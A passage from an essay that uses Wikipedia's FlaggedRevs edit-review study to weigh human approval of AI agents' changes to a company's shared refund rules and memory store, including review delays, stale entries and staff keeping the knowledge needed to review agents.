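The averages cover editions with very different review speeds. When the researchers wrote, an edit by someone without an account typically waited two hours for review on German Wikipedia, which had 19,994 reviewers, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had 2,422. The study didn't separately measure how such long waits affect contributors. In 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped letting more editions adopt the system, because of technical problems and the staff time it required.

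### Contributors that don't mind waiting

The finding about visible bad edits should also apply to agents, because they can't follow a bad entry while it is outside the live store. The finding about participation matters much less, because an agent doesn't get discouraged when its proposal waits two weeks. A company therefore has more reason to worry about the reviewers' backlog.

The finding that people's edits didn't improve under FlaggedRevs applies only partly to agents. The system didn't notify editors whether a reviewer had accepted or rejected their work, so they had little feedback to learn from. A workflow that records why reviewers reject changes can give agents that feedback.

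Wikipedia's way of deciding which editors to trust would also need to change for agents. A person may take months to make 300 edits and is still the same person afterwards. An agent could make that many in a few days, and if the company then replaced the model behind it, the new model would inherit a record of trust it had not earned.

A delay does more harm when agents act on the old text in the meantime. Suppose the refund skill contains a mistake that affects every small refund, and the company handles 400 of those a week. Agents would process about five more refunds before the correction took effect with German Wikipedia's typical delay of two hours, and more than 740 with Russian Wikipedia's 13 days.

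*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines a memory entry as stale when a newer record has withdrawn what the entry states. Stale entries are easy to miss because their links to the original source are still correct. A manager who follows the link from a stored rule will find a real document that supports it, but finance may have replaced that document last month. If the update is waiting for approval, the system should at least show agents that the current rule is in dispute.

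### What the staff still know

Oversight may also change what people remember, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The table separates what researchers have measured from what is only plausible, and includes ways the refund company could test for these effects.

| Possible effect | Status | How the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| Approving changes keeps staff familiar with procedures | Conjecture | Ask reviewers and other staff to handle difficult refunds without an agent |
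| Approval preserves reasons | Conjecture; a field for reasons exists in a proposed design | Ask a new manager to explain old rules from the store alone |
| Slow approval leaves the store out of date | True by definition if the old entry stays in use; Wikipedia's delays are measured, the harm to agents' work is not | Record how long corrections wait and what agents do meanwhile |
| Slow approval drives staff to private stores | Conjecture | Ask staff which notes they use, and compare these with the shared rules |

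Reviewing what agents store can help staff stay familiar with the work. A refund manager who reads each important change will know what the agents do and could take over if they failed. If the agents maintain their own skills for two years and nobody reads them, the company may have no one left who can tell a sensible refund rule from a bad one, and so no one qualified to review the agents' changes.

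However, approving edits may teach the manager only part of a procedure. She sees the lines that changed and may not read the rest for months. If she approves from habit, she won't learn even those lines. The company could have her read the complete refund skill twice a year or handle a few refunds herself. Either would probably teach her more than another hundred approvals.

An organisation is more likely to keep the reasons for a decision if the approval form has a field for them, because they are easiest to write down when the decision is made. The poor scores for chains of reasons in OrgMemBench suggest storing the explanation next to the rule, as a process atom does, so that an agent doesn't have to piece it together from old emails. However, people can fill a required field with phrases like "approved as discussed", which would be useless to a manager who wasn't at the discussion.

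Slow approval could undermine all of this by leading staff to keep private instructions. A clerk who corrects an agent on Monday and sees the same mistake on Tuesday may stop reporting mistakes because she no longer expects a response. She may instead paste her own instructions into each conversation, and her colleagues may copy them. Kirchdorfer and colleagues expect separate stores of this kind to duplicate rules and then become inconsistent. In their example, a company lowers its limit for invoice mismatches from €250 to €100. If twenty clerks keep the limit in private instructions, somebody has to find and change all twenty copies instead of one shared rule.
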